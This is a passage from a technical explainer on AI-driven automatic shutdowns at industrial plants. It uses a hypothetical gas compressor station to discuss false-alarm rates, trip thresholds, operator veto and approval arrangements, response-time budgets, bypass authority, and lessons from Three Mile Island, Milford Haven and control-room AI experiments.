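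0.095 / (0.095 + 5.3) ≈ 1.8%

These are the same invented figures as before. The share of trips that are real is low because leaks are rare. A more sensitive detector would hardly help, since catching every leak would raise the share only to 1.9%. For half of all trips to be real, the AI could make only one false positive in about 5.5 million decisions. Deciding every ten minutes instead of every minute would reduce wrong trips to about one every two years, but gas could then escape for up to ten minutes before the next decision.

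In a real plant, false positives come in runs. If a plume of steam looks like gas at 8:00, it probably still does at 8:01. The calculation leaves this out because it assumes that each minute's decision is independent of the others. With runs, the average is still 5.3 false readings a year, but each run causes only one trip. If each false reading has an 80% chance of being followed by another, runs last five minutes on average and the station has about one wrong trip a year.

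Engineers often require several positive readings in a row before a trip. If each false positive has an 80% chance of being followed by another, 64% of runs of false positives last at least three readings, so requiring three prevents only about a third of wrong trips. Assuming independent readings would give one wrong trip in about two billion years, which is too implausible for the assumption to be credible. Requiring three readings also delays every correct trip by two minutes, during which a leak of 0.1 kilograms a second releases another 12 kilograms. Requiring different kinds of sensor to agree can help more, because steam that causes a false positive on a camera may not cause one on a microphone.

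Missed readings also come in runs, because a leak hidden behind a pipe stays hidden minute after minute. The 5% miss rate therefore has to be the share of leaks that the AI misses. If it were an independent chance of missing a leak at each reading, the AI would catch practically every leak within a few minutes.

### When is a trip worth its cost?

A trip can be the right decision even if it will probably turn out to be wrong. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, C_wrong the harm done by a wrong shutdown, and C_miss the extra harm done by missing a real hazard compared with shutting down for it. Then

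expected cost of tripping = (1 − p) × C_wrong

expected cost of carrying on = p × C_miss

Tripping costs less when

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

If a miss costs 100 times as much as a wrong trip, the threshold for tripping is 1/101, or about 1%. The detector's alarms are real 1.8% of the time, so tripping on them is justified on average, even though more than 98% of the trips will be wrong. If a miss costs only ten times as much, the threshold rises to 9%, and tripping on the same alarms is no longer justified.

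The break-even ratio for this detector is about 55, far below the 500 in the comparison of advising with acting. That comparison assumed that without an automatic trip, an operator would still act on nine out of ten true warnings, whereas the formula assumes that the equipment keeps running unless the AI trips it.

Somebody has to decide how the cost of a missed leak compares with the cost of a wrong shutdown. If a wrong shutdown costs $300,000, a ratio of 100 means treating a missed leak as a $30 million loss, including any deaths. A software supplier who picks an alarm limit because it gives a good test score has also chosen a ratio, probably without knowing it. The plant's owner and its process safety engineers are better placed to choose, and they should have to write the ratio down and defend it to the workers and the regulator.

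The company's accounts are a poor guide because much of the harm falls on other people. Risknowlogy suggests that the severity of a wrong trip depends partly on the company's financial strength and insurance. That makes sense for a budget, but customers still lose their heating when the gas stops, even if the company is insured. The company will underestimate C_wrong and trip too readily if it leaves out harm to customers, and it will underestimate C_miss and wait too long if it leaves out injuries to neighbours.

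In process safety, the cost-ratio formula can help choose a threshold only within the limits the company has already set on missed and wrong shutdowns. If that threshold lets through more leaks than the company tolerates, the company has to lower it or get a better detector.

The formula also requires p to be a true probability, which a model's score usually isn't. A model is calibrated if a leak is present in about 1% of the cases it scores at 1%, and likewise for every other score. Suppose developers train the detector on equal numbers of recordings with and without leaks. Even if its scores are perfectly calibrated for that mixture, a score of 99% means only that such a recording is 99 times as likely to occur when there is a leak as when there isn't. At the station, a new leak begins in roughly one minute out of 5.3 million, so the chance that this recording shows a new leak is about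 99 in 5.3 million, or one in 53,000. The score would have to reach about 99.998% before the chance of a new leak reached 1%.

Developers can correct the scores for the rarity of leaks, but they need real leaks to check the correction, and this station has one every ten years.

### An agent that reboots live processes

Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, built an AI agent that makes a similar choice after a cyberattack. (OT, or operational technology, means the computers that monitor and control industrial equipment.) If an intruder may have reached a running process, the agent can reboot it, which may interrupt production, or leave it alone and risk sabotage.

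The two researchers, at KTH in Stockholm, built a software replica of a small plant with two water tanks, a controller for each tank and three supervisory computers. The attacker starts in the office network and tries to tamper with the tanks. Every 30 seconds the agent receives six counts of network traffic. It can then wait, reset one supervisory computer, reset one tank process, or reset everything. A reset restarts the component and changes its login details and network address, which shuts the attacker out.

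Le and Stadler assigned 10 penalty points for each 30-second period in which a tank process is corrupted, and 3 for each reset. Their simplest strategy, a fixed rule, resets the process if 10 times the estimated probability of corruption exceeds 3, which means a probability above 30%. The trip formula gives the same threshold. A reset adds 3 points even when it is needed, so a miss adds 7 points more than a justified reset, and 3 / (3 + 7) is 30%.

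The more advanced agents used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to reduce its total penalty. Le and Stadler recorded traffic on the replica for 40,000 periods, about 14 days, and used it to build a faster simulation in which an agent could train in about an hour. The best agent kept 500 guesses about how far the attack had progressed and updated them from the traffic. In simulation it had lower penalties than the fixed rule against an attacker who rushes to the tanks, one who explores the network first and one who avoids recently reset machines. Part of the difference is probably because the fixed rule considers only the current period, while a corrupted process adds another 10 points every period until someone resets it.

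Le and Stadler then ran the best agent on the replica, 20 times against each attacker. It did somewhat worse than in simulation but still came close to an idealised agent that could see everything the attacker did. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent updates its guesses with a model of the attacker's behaviour, and that a real defender would rarely have such an accurate one. Le and Stadler did not test other plants or kinds of attack.

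The researchers also say that their work does not yet consider operational safety, which is the most serious gap for a plant. A process reset carries a 3-point penalty whether the tank is half full or about to overflow. The agent has learned to minimise the penalties it was given, which leave out the main reason rebooting a live process can be dangerous. The researchers plan to add safety constraints when they test the approach on an industrial testbed.

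### Doing less than a full stop

The trip formula offers only two choices, but many plants have others. A UK refinery needed a trip to protect its steam system if the water spray that cools the steam failed. An article in the refining magazine PTQ (2025) describes how engineers simulated the failure and chose two temperature limits. The lower limit trips the plant only after a set delay, which gives the control system time to recover from a less severe failure. The higher limit is for failures too severe to allow that delay. The simulation indicated that this would avoid unnecessary shutdowns without weakening the protection.

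The compressor station could respond in stages as well. On a weak alarm, the AI might stop the compressor nearest the suspected leak, lower the pressure and sound a signal for people to leave the building. Suppose, again with invented figures, that this costs a tenth as much as a wrong full shutdown and prevents 80% of the harm from a real leak. If a missed leak costs 100 times as much as a wrong full shutdown, the options compare as follows, with one wrong full shutdown as the unit of cost:

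| Response | Expected cost | At the average alarm (p = 1.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100p | 1.8 |
| Partial response | 0.1 + 20p | 0.46 |
| Full shutdown | 1 − p | 0.98 |

The partial response is cheapest when the chance of a leak is between about 0.1% and 4.3%. It also gives someone time to look at the camera images before the whole station stops. But if it prevented less than about half of the harm, a full shutdown would be better for the average alarm. Engineers would also have to analyse the partial response for its own hazards, since the remaining compressors may have to work harder.

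Machinery standards also allow gentler stops. In a Stop Category 1, the machine keeps power until it has come to a controlled halt. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their robot's balanced halt to this category, but leave open whether and when the robot's power can be cut.

The right way to stop can also depend on what the equipment is doing. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) argues that when an industrial robot loses its authorisation in the middle of a task, stopping halfway can create risks of its own. Automation teams should therefore define approved exit states, the conditions in which the equipment may end up when it has to break off. Some already exist, such as the position a valve takes when it loses power, or those in ISA-88, a standard for controlling batch processes, but engineers need to check whether they cover every case.

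At the compressor station, a unit at full load might stop while its oil pumps keep running. A unit that staff are preparing to start may first have to finish flushing air out of its pipework, because stopping halfway could leave a flammable mixture of gas and air inside. If engineers define these sequences beforehand, the AI only has to decide when to leave normal operation, and conventional logic can carry out the right sequence. Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing such a design by withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing the equipment's response with the approved plan. Engineers should also record how long the command takes to reach the actuator.

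## Where can a person be placed in the shutdown decision?

Once engineers have defined how the compressor station will stop, they have to decide whether and at what point a person takes part in each shutdown decision. The AI system can advise a person or act on its own, but there are other options. The time available rules out many of them, because a person who needs ten minutes to make sense of an alarm can't approve a shutdown that has to happen within ten seconds.

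### Four arrangements

Suppose the AI detects a possible leak at 3:00 in the morning.

In the simplest arrangement, the AI recommends a shutdown but has no connection to the valves. When it detects a possible leak, a warning appears in the control room. The operator investigates and presses the shutdown button if the leak looks real.

The AI could instead request approval. It prepares the shutdown command, and the valves close only when the operator confirms. For the operator, this is almost the same as receiving a recommendation, but it gives engineers more to worry about because the AI is now connected to the valves and a software fault could send the command without approval.

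If the operator has a veto, the AI might announce at 3:00 that the station will trip at 3:05. The operator can cancel the trip during those five minutes; otherwise, the valves close.

The AI can also trip the station at once. The valves start to close at 3:00, and the operator reviews the images and recordings afterwards to find out whether there was a leak.

Recommendations and approval requests put a human in the loop, since nothing happens until a person acts. A veto puts the human on the loop, as does an immediate trip if someone is watching and can intervene. If a person only reads the record the next morning, "after-the-loop" is the better term. *Principles into Practice*, a publication on the ethics of military AI, uses it for review once the system has finished.

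Other sources define these terms differently. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* includes people who give guidance, correct errors or make final decisions, which could cover all four arrangements. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues argue that many systems called "human-in-the-loop" should be called "AI-in-the-loop", because the human is in control and the AI only supports them. An AI that recommends a shutdown is an example. According to Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), "in the loop" was originally an engineering term for a person who could halt the system, which would include a person with a veto.

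The label "human in the loop" is of little use to an engineer, though it may matter legally because Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that setups with the same name can have very different effects and often fail for reasons outside the person's control. For example, a setup would fail this way if the approval request reached the operator only ten seconds before the valves had to close.

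A large leak is more dangerous than a small one, but it also leaves less time to wait for a person to approve a shutdown. Common advice on where to place the person can therefore be the wrong way round for shutdowns. The publisher IT Revolution, for example, recommends a human in the loop for high-risk tasks and a human on the loop for lower-risk ones.

### How much time is left for the person?

The process safety time has to cover the work of the machines as well as the person, so

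time for the person = process safety time − detection − computing − communication − valve closing

In another example with invented figures, a slow leak in the compressor building takes 20 minutes to build up a dangerous cloud, and a fast one takes 10 seconds. The example assumes that the station has a quicker detector on site and quicker valves for the fast leak.

| | Slow leak | Fast leak |
|---|---|---|
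| Process safety time | 20 min | 10 s |
| Detection (wait for the next reading) | 1 min | 1 s |
| Computing | 1 min | 0.5 s |
| Communication | 10 s | 0.5 s |
| Valve closing | 50 s | 6 s |
| Left for the person | 17 min | 2 s |

Nobody can notice, diagnose and act in two seconds. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* (Rajeshkumar, 2026) uses the same 10 seconds as an example of a process safety time that makes automation mandatory. A person can neither approve nor veto the shutdown, which leaves an immediate trip with a review afterwards. The station's original AI, which takes a reading once a minute, would also be too slow.

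For the slow leak, the operator might take one minute to notice the alarm, ten to diagnose it and one to press the button, a total of 12 minutes with five to spare. The diagnosis time comes from *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), which allows ten minutes in a complex unit and five where the alarm is unambiguous and needs little or no diagnosis. (An IPL is an independent protection layer.) The ten-minute figure is based on 1983 work on nuclear control rooms, which suggested that operators have a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis in ten minutes and a 99% chance in 40. At the compressor station, 40 minutes is twice the whole process safety time.

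Bridges and colleagues also usually want the whole response to take no more than half the process safety time, or 10 minutes here. The machines need three minutes, which leaves the operator seven, just enough for one minute to notice the alarm, five to diagnose it and one to act. The operator's response would then qualify only if the alarm needed very little diagnosis, but an alarm that is false 98% of the time needs a lot.

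Practitioners disagree about the minimum time an operator needs to respond. Bridges and colleagues ask for more than five minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and more than ten if someone has to go out into the plant. Rajeshkumar gives 10 to 15 minutes. exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009) assumes that operators succeed 90% of the time if they have more than 20 minutes and somebody is always monitoring the process. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) cites an industry guideline of 20 to 30 minutes for safety alarms. The slow leak's 17 minutes would be enough under the first two sources but not the last two. These figures are rules of thumb, and a company shouldn't choose one because it gives the answer the company wants.

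Real processes often leave less time than this. Akintoye and Harrow estimate the time available by dividing the gap between the alarm point and the equipment's limit by the rate of change. In one of their examples, a distillation column has an alarm at 0.9 bar and a design limit of 5.3 bar. If the pressure rose by 0.5 bar a minute (an invented rate), the operator would have about nine minutes. All three upsets they simulated in a xylene plant design left well under 20 minutes, so they concluded that an operator's response to those alarms could not serve as a safety layer.

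The interval that starts at the alarm is different from the process safety time, which, as defined here, starts at the deviation. PTQ treats them as separate quantities. This distinction matters because an engineer who confuses them may subtract the detection time twice or forget to subtract it.

The time budget also shrinks as equipment ages. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, Dearden recommends leaving enough margin for parts that slow down, such as valves in fouling service. If the fast leak's valve slowed from six seconds to nine, the automatic response would take 11 seconds and come too late.

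Companies can use drills to measure the human part of the time budget. Bridges and colleagues report 98 tests at plants belonging to three companies, in which randomly chosen operators received a card describing a critical alarm and had to carry out the response. Every operator succeeded. Average times for the different tasks ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, and the limits ranged from 10 to 30 minutes. This is encouraging evidence that trained operators know what to do, but they didn't have to notice the alarm themselves, and the card probably gave them little reason to suspect a false alarm. Drills for the leak detector should start with an alarm on the normal screen and include many false ones. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also looks for timed demonstrations of manual actions after a fire, with staff carrying out the actions as far as possible.

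### When the operator is part of the safety function

If a shutdown depends on a person, functional safety engineers include that person in the reliability calculation. The first edition of IEC 61511, as published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, requires designers to specify how available and reliable the operator's action must be. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) describes the same principle, that the operator's role belongs in the design, analysis and validation of the safety system.

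HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* counts the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses as one function. If the company claims that this function reduces risk by more than a factor of ten, HSE treats all of it as a safety instrumented system. Rajeshkumar would also validate the pushbutton, its wiring, the written procedure and the training.

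This has an awkward consequence for approval. With the earlier miss rates of 5% for the AI and 10% for the operator, and no other protection to catch the leak, the function fails on

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%

of demands, which is too often for any safety integrity level. With HSE's best case for an operator, a failure rate of 1%, the result is about 6%, in the SIL 1 band. Even a perfect AI could not lift the function above SIL 1 if a typical operator had to approve every trip.

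A company also can't count the AI and the operator who relies on it as two layers of protection. Bridges and colleagues require a human response to be as independent of the other layers as any other protection. If the AI misses a leak, the operator waiting for its warning won't respond either. An operator who finds the leak with a separate gas detector could count as a second layer, but not if the same operator caused the leak. The fatigue, distraction or faulty instruction that may have led to the first mistake would still be present when the operator had to correct it.

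### If nobody answers

The operator may not respond because they are on the phone, dealing with another alarm or away from the desk. The plant then keeps running if the system needs their approval to shut it down, but shuts down if they only have a veto.

The difference is large even if operators behave identically in both arrangements. In the earlier example, operators failed to act on 10% of true warnings. Suppose they didn't answer 8% of true warnings in time and wrongly rejected another 2%. Suppose they also leave 8% of false alarms unanswered. The other figures stay the same.

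| Arrangement | Leaks without a shutdown | Wrong shutdowns a year |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation or approval | 13.5% | 0.5 |
| Veto | 5.9% | 1.0 |
| Immediate trip | 4.0% | 5.3 |

Replacing approval with a veto causes about 56 extra wrong shutdowns for each extra leak caught, while replacing it with an immediate trip causes about 500. The veto's ratio is lower because the operator still stops most of the false alarms. Moving from a veto to an immediate trip would cause about 2,300 extra wrong shutdowns for each additional leak caught. The veto therefore looks like the best arrangement when a leak leaves enough time for the operator to act, unless a missed leak is extraordinarily expensive.

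The table leaves out the gas that keeps escaping during the five-minute countdown. Operators may also behave differently when doing nothing means a shutdown. An operator who needs more time to think might cancel the trip to stop the countdown. If that raised wrong vetoes from 2% to 10% of true warnings, and operators answered every true warning, the veto would miss as many leaks as approval. Automation bias could have the opposite effect and lead operators to let false trips go through unchecked.

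Shutting down when no one responds in time is a sensible default where a wrong shutdown does little harm. If stopping is itself hazardous, or would cut off heating in a freezing week, the system could respond with a partial shutdown or another limited action instead. The company should choose the default before the system goes live and write it into the safety requirements. Otherwise, the programmer who decides what happens when the timer runs out will make a safety decision without intending to.

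### Remote and unstaffed sites

Many compressor stations have nobody on site at night. The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* warns that an operator's response may not qualify as protection if the site lacks continuous staffing or the operator has other critical work, such as unloading tankers. If the nearest technician is 45 minutes away, no one can inspect the slow leak within the 20 minutes it allows. A remote operator can look at the camera images, but these are the same images the AI has just classified, and a leak hidden behind a pipe won't appear in them.

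One control room may also supervise many stations. Suppose the AI raises the same false alarm at twenty stations at once, and a single operator needs 12 minutes to deal with each. The operator can handle only one in the 17 minutes available, so the other nineteen stations shut down or keep running according to the system's default for when nobody responds. An experienced operator might quickly realise that twenty simultaneous leaks are implausible, but that helps only if the system lets the operator respond to the alarms as a group.

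The communication link can also fail, and the station then cannot receive an approval, however alert the operator is. If the operator has a veto instead, a computer at the station can run the countdown and trip the equipment unless a cancellation arrives. A broken link then causes a wrong shutdown only if a false alarm occurs while it is down.

NTNU points out that much of the testing and inspection of offshore safety systems is manual and depends on people being there. An unstaffed station may therefore lose the person who would have found a seized valve, as well as the one who could have vetoed a trip.

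### Who may trip, block and restart?

Any operator who suspects a leak should be able to stop the station without asking permission, because the worst likely result is an unnecessary shutdown. Blocking a shutdown needs more authority, because doing so by mistake can leave the plant with no protection. The first edition of IEC 61511, from the Bureau of Indian Standards, reflects this difference. It normally requires a manual shutdown control, such as an emergency stop button, that works independently of the logic solver. For bypasses, which temporarily prevent a safety function from acting, it requires key locks or passwords and a way to alert the operator to any bypass. A bypass must not disable the alarms or the manual shutdown.

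Automation Forum's *IEC 61511 Safety Bypass and Override* describes how several people can share the decision to bypass a function. A maintenance engineer requests the bypass and proposes substitute measures. Operations staff check that current conditions allow the work, and a safety engineer checks that the bypass won't disable other protection. Plant management makes the final decision on especially risky or unusually long bypasses. For the leak detector, a substitute measure might be a technician who stays at the station with a portable gas detector while the AI is out of service.

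Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* recommends basing the permitted duration of a bypass on the repair time or online test interval that engineers assumed in the reliability calculation. For example, a function with a probability of failure on demand of 0.005 is in the SIL 2 band. Eight hours of bypass a year add about 0.001 and leave it in that band. A week adds 0.019, which brings the total to 0.024 and drops the function to SIL 1 unless substitute measures make up the difference.

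A veto is in effect a very short bypass, granted by the same person who is under pressure to keep the gas flowing. A prudent design would let a veto cancel only the AI's trip, and only for the current alarm, while the fixed gas detectors and the emergency stop keep working. The veto should also lapse after a set time. If the AI still detects a leak then, a second person should have to agree before anyone cancels the trip again.

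Restarting calls for different judgement from shutting down. Resetting the system only releases the trip, so before starting the compressors, staff still have to find out why the station tripped, whether anyone is inside the building and whether gas has collected there. The Enbridge operators at Marshall restarted their pipeline without confirming that it was intact.

Another reason not to let the AI decide at the compressor station is that its microphones and cameras cannot detect a hole in the pipe after the valves close and the pressure falls. The hole no longer hisses or produces a visible jet of gas, so a cleared alarm is almost no evidence that the pipe is intact. A better test is to refill the isolated section to a low pressure, close it off again and watch whether the pressure holds. Conventional logic could keep the compressors from starting until the section passes this test, but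 a person should make the final decision.

### What the operator has to see

HSE expects every alarm to identify the condition, the affected plant, the required action, the priority, the time and the alarm's status. An alarm that counts as a safety function should also look different from the others and stay visible while it is active. An operator who has to judge an AI's decision needs more information than this.

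When the AI raises an alarm, the screen should show why, for example by marking the suspected plume in the image and naming the microphone that picked up the sound. A message that says only "Gas leak, compressor 2" gives the operator nothing to check. The screen should also show the unprocessed image, the recording and the readings of the fixed gas detectors, so that the operator can recognise a false alarm, for example if the "plume" is steam from a vent. A normal gas detector reading is weaker evidence of a false alarm, because the detector may have missed the leak.

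Confidence is hard to display well. An operator who reads "99%" will probably think a leak is almost certain, although the real chance may be only one in 53,000 because leaks are so rare. A message such as "About 2% of alarms like this are real" is less misleading, but it could persuade a tired operator to ignore the alarm, even at a plant where a 2% chance is enough to justify a shutdown. The display should therefore also show what the company wants done at that probability.

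The countdown should end at the last moment the valves can start closing and still finish in time. The system records when it detected the leak, not when the leak began, so the countdown has to subtract the longest plausible delay between the two. For the slow leak, a clock that started at 20 minutes when the alarm appeared would overstate the operator's remaining time by about three minutes.

The operator's response should need as little thought as possible. HSE asks for a "simple, obvious and invariant" written procedure for each safety alarm, and Bridges and colleagues want operators to be able to open the troubleshooting guide with a single click. Their guides include a step for deciding whether the alarm is real. For the leak detector, that step could be a fixed rule that the operator may cancel the trip only if they can identify the source of the false alarm, such as a steaming vent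 or a crew releasing gas on purpose. An operator who merely doubts the AI would have to let the station trip.

After the trip, the operator needs to know whether it worked. *Final element failure alarms* (Kemble, 2022) discusses alarms that sound when a safety function has acted but a valve has not reached its safe position. Such an alarm gives the operator a chance to close another valve or start an evacuation. But it may come too late or be lost among the many other alarms that a trip sets off, and operators may come to treat its absence as proof that the plant is safe. A switch on the valve can show that the actuator has moved even though gas is still passing through, so the operator should also see the pressure and flow on both sides of the valve.

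## How well do people supervise automatic shutdowns?

The comparison of approval, veto and immediate trip was based on the assumption that operators fail to act on one true warning in ten. That may be realistic for a clear alarm on a quiet shift, but accident reports and experiments suggest it is too optimistic in an emergency and far too optimistic when the AI is wrong.

### Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

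On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut down automatically after losing its normal water supply. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so the reactor still needed cooling. A relief valve opened to let off pressure as designed but then stuck open, and coolant escaped for more than two hours. An automatic safety system began injecting 1,000 gallons of water a minute, but the operators cut the flow to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the injection running.

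The operators seemed to have good reason for what they did. A panel light showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and they took this to mean that it had closed. The water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling system under pressure, was high, and they had learned to keep it within limits. The President's Commission found that they feared the whole system was filling with water, when it was actually losing so much that the core was uncovered for long periods.

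A veto over the leak detector could fail in the same way. It is sensible to let operators cancel a trip only if they can identify the source of a false alarm, but the operators at Three Mile Island would have met that condition, because their explanation fitted both the light and the water level. A stricter rule would also require operators to check a reading that could prove their explanation wrong. For instance, an operator who blames steam from a vent would have to confirm that the vent is open and the pipeline pressure is steady.

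In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there had also interfered with the injection. There were no serious consequences because the plant was running at only 9% power and a backup valve stopped the flow through the stuck valve about 20 minutes later. An engineer at the manufacturer, an official at the nuclear regulator and an engineer at another power company all recognised the danger before 1979, but nobody passed clear instructions to other plants. A company that gives operators a veto should therefore investigate every cancelled trip, including those that had no consequences.

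On 24 July 1994, operators at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales tried to keep a unit running when they should have shut it down. A lightning storm had upset the plant that morning, and an explosion followed about five hours later. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* records that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. Flammable liquid built up behind the valve, overflowed into the flare system and escaped. The operators' screens gave them no overview of the process, and the number of alarms made their response less effective. They received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, one every two or three seconds.

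The operators at Milford Haven had the authority to stop the plant and hours in which to do it. Having enough time therefore doesn't guarantee that a person will act, especially if they treat each new alarm as a reason to try another repair. No AI was involved in either accident, and two famous disasters can't establish how often operators get such decisions wrong, because nobody writes an official report when they get them right.

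### How often does an operator fail to respond?

The usual failure probability of 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm applies only if the alarm is clear, the response is written down and practised, there is enough time to respond, and the operator is present and was not involved in whatever caused the problem. If any of these conditions is not met, the usual practice is to claim no risk reduction from the operator.

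The value of 0.1 is more a convention than a measurement, and operators do better in tests under good conditions. Nobody failed in the 98 drills that Bridges and colleagues described. If the true failure rate were 3%, 98 straight successes would still happen about one time in 20, so the drills suggest a rate below roughly 3% for operators who already know what the alarm is. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) reports 22 errors in 518 tasks on a digital interface, or 4.25%. Individual error rates ranged from 2.3% to 7.0%, but with only two to six errors in 86 tasks, the variation could easily be due to chance.

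Some participants in the nuclear test confused display windows with nearly identical labels, such as "0 KBE DW101" and "0 KBE DW001". Operators who supervise twenty similar compressor stations from one control room could make the same mistake. They might, for example, correctly recognize a false alarm but cancel the trip at the wrong station.

The drills and the nuclear test did not measure whether an operator will believe an alarm that has been false fifty times before. The 0.1 figure also does not cover harmful actions. Hydrocarbon Processing points out that an incorrect or delayed response can trigger an incident as well as fail to prevent one. The operators at Three Mile Island made such a response when they cut back the injection.

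The assumed rate of operator failure strongly affects the estimated risk. If the operator in the opening gas vessel example failed half the time instead of one time in ten, the trip would face a demand every 20 years instead of every 100, and the vessel would burst once in 4,000 years instead of the tolerated once in 20,000.

### When alarms come too fast

Industry guidance recommends limits on how many alarms an operator receives. The American standard ISA-18.2 treats an average of about one alarm per ten minutes as acceptable in normal operation, and about two per ten minutes as the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide, has similar benchmarks. At Milford Haven, the rate in the final minutes was about 25 times the flood threshold.

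These limits rest largely on industry experience, and they suit alarms that an operator can deal with quickly. The slow gas leak at the compressor station takes 12 minutes of an operator's time. An operator could not keep up with one such alarm every ten minutes, although the average rate would look acceptable.

The limits also cover only the number of alarms, not their accuracy. The leak detector raises 5.3 false alarms a year, so a control room overseeing twenty stations would receive about two a week. That rate would pass an audit of alarm rates, even though more than 98% of the detector's alarms are false. Operators are more likely to miss its alarm after something else has gone wrong, since a single compressor trip can set off a string of low-flow and low-pressure alarms. More than 100 alarms sounded early in the Three Mile Island accident, and the printer that recorded them fell more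 than an hour behind.

### Attention and skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why reliable automation makes supervision harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the rest, which includes taking over when the automation fails. But operators lose their skills without practice, and automation takes that practice away. People are also bad at watching for long periods when almost nothing happens. An operator who has to step in needs time to work out what state the plant is in, usually when there is the least time to do so. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training.

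The hypothetical compressor station is an extreme case. An operator there has to find a leak without the AI's help only about once in 200 years, so nobody will stay good at it through experience.

Automation bias is a separate problem because it can affect even skilled, well-rested operators. It can lead an operator to confirm a shutdown for a plume that is obviously steam, or to overlook a hissing pipe because the AI has raised no alarm. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Making operators more sceptical would reduce over-reliance, but at a station with one real leak in ten years, it could easily lead them to ignore that leak.

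The survey *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) argues that long dependence on automation weakens people's ability to notice and correct anomalies. The Boeing 737 Max crashes, which it gives as an example, are a poor one because the crews fought software that was pushing the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. A better lesson for plant designers is that an automatic safety function can be wrong and still be very hard to override in time.

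*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* examined what predicts whether people catch errors that automation misses. Participants in simulated air traffic control had to resolve aircraft conflicts that the automation had missed. They were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each unit their workload rose above their own usual level, and 1.4 times less likely for each unit their fatigue did. Neither workload nor fatigue predicted how quickly they responded. Participants were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a missed conflict for each unit their trust in the automation rose above its usual level. These are correlations, and trust might have been higher when the task was going well, but they give little support to the idea that distrust by itself makes someone a better supervisor.

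### Control-room experiments with AI support

The most relevant experiments come from a European project that simulated a plant making formaldehyde from methanol. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 volunteers in four groups, mostly chemical engineering students with an average age of 25. The first group had the basic control screens. The second also had alarm prioritisation, which separates critical alarms from the rest. The third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures instead of paper ones. The fourth had all of this plus an AI that detected the fault early, warned of its consequences and listed the steps for recovery.

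Every participant faced three upsets. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and in another the tank lost its main nitrogen supply. The hardest began with a cooling fault that only a field operator could repair. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, during a flood of alarms. Compared with the group that had everything except the AI, the AI group performed as follows:

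| Upset | Time to first action | Accuracy of adjustments | Failures to control the upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails | Faster | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Nitrogen supply fails | Faster | Better | No clear difference |
| Reactor cooling fails, with an alarm flood | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

In the two easier upsets, the AI group also recovered the plant sooner and set off fewer alarms. These effects are probably real, because chance would very rarely produce such results. In the hard upset, which involved an alarm flood, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. The AI therefore seems to have helped least when operators most needed help. The flood may not be the reason, because this upset also affected a different part of the plant and had a cause that nobody in the control room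 could fix.

The AI didn't clearly reduce failures in any of the upsets, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. With 21 people left in each of the two groups for analysis, even a fall in the failure rate from 50% to 25% would usually have gone undetected.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 participants with and without the AI on the same simulator. The two studies may share participants, so they do not independently confirm each other. The AI group reacted faster, followed the written procedure more accurately and reported a lower workload, but it had less situation awareness, or grasp of what the plant was doing. (The paper's abstract reports an increase in situation awareness, which its comparison of the groups contradicts.) Final recovery was about the same in both groups.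 Eye-tracking showed that people with the AI looked more at its suggestion than at the procedure. This is efficient when the suggestion is good, but it could lead an operator to miss a bad one.

The paper also describes an earlier test, with 32 graduate students, of a decision-support system for nuclear operators that reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. Results like these are fair evidence for giving operators AI advice, but weaker evidence about supervising a shutdown. The formaldehyde experiments ranked a plant shutdown as the worst outcome after an implosion or an overheated reactor, so a participant who prudently stopped the plant would have scored badly.

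### What happens when the AI is wrong?

The formaldehyde experiments can't show how people respond to wrong advice, because Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as optimal and counted departures from them as human error. Evidence on that has to come from outside industrial plants.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and people recruited online on judgements about tutoring. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than people who saw none. Among those shown only the AI's answer, the online participants were wrong on 75.5% of these questions. Expertise helped, but tutors were still wrong on 66%.

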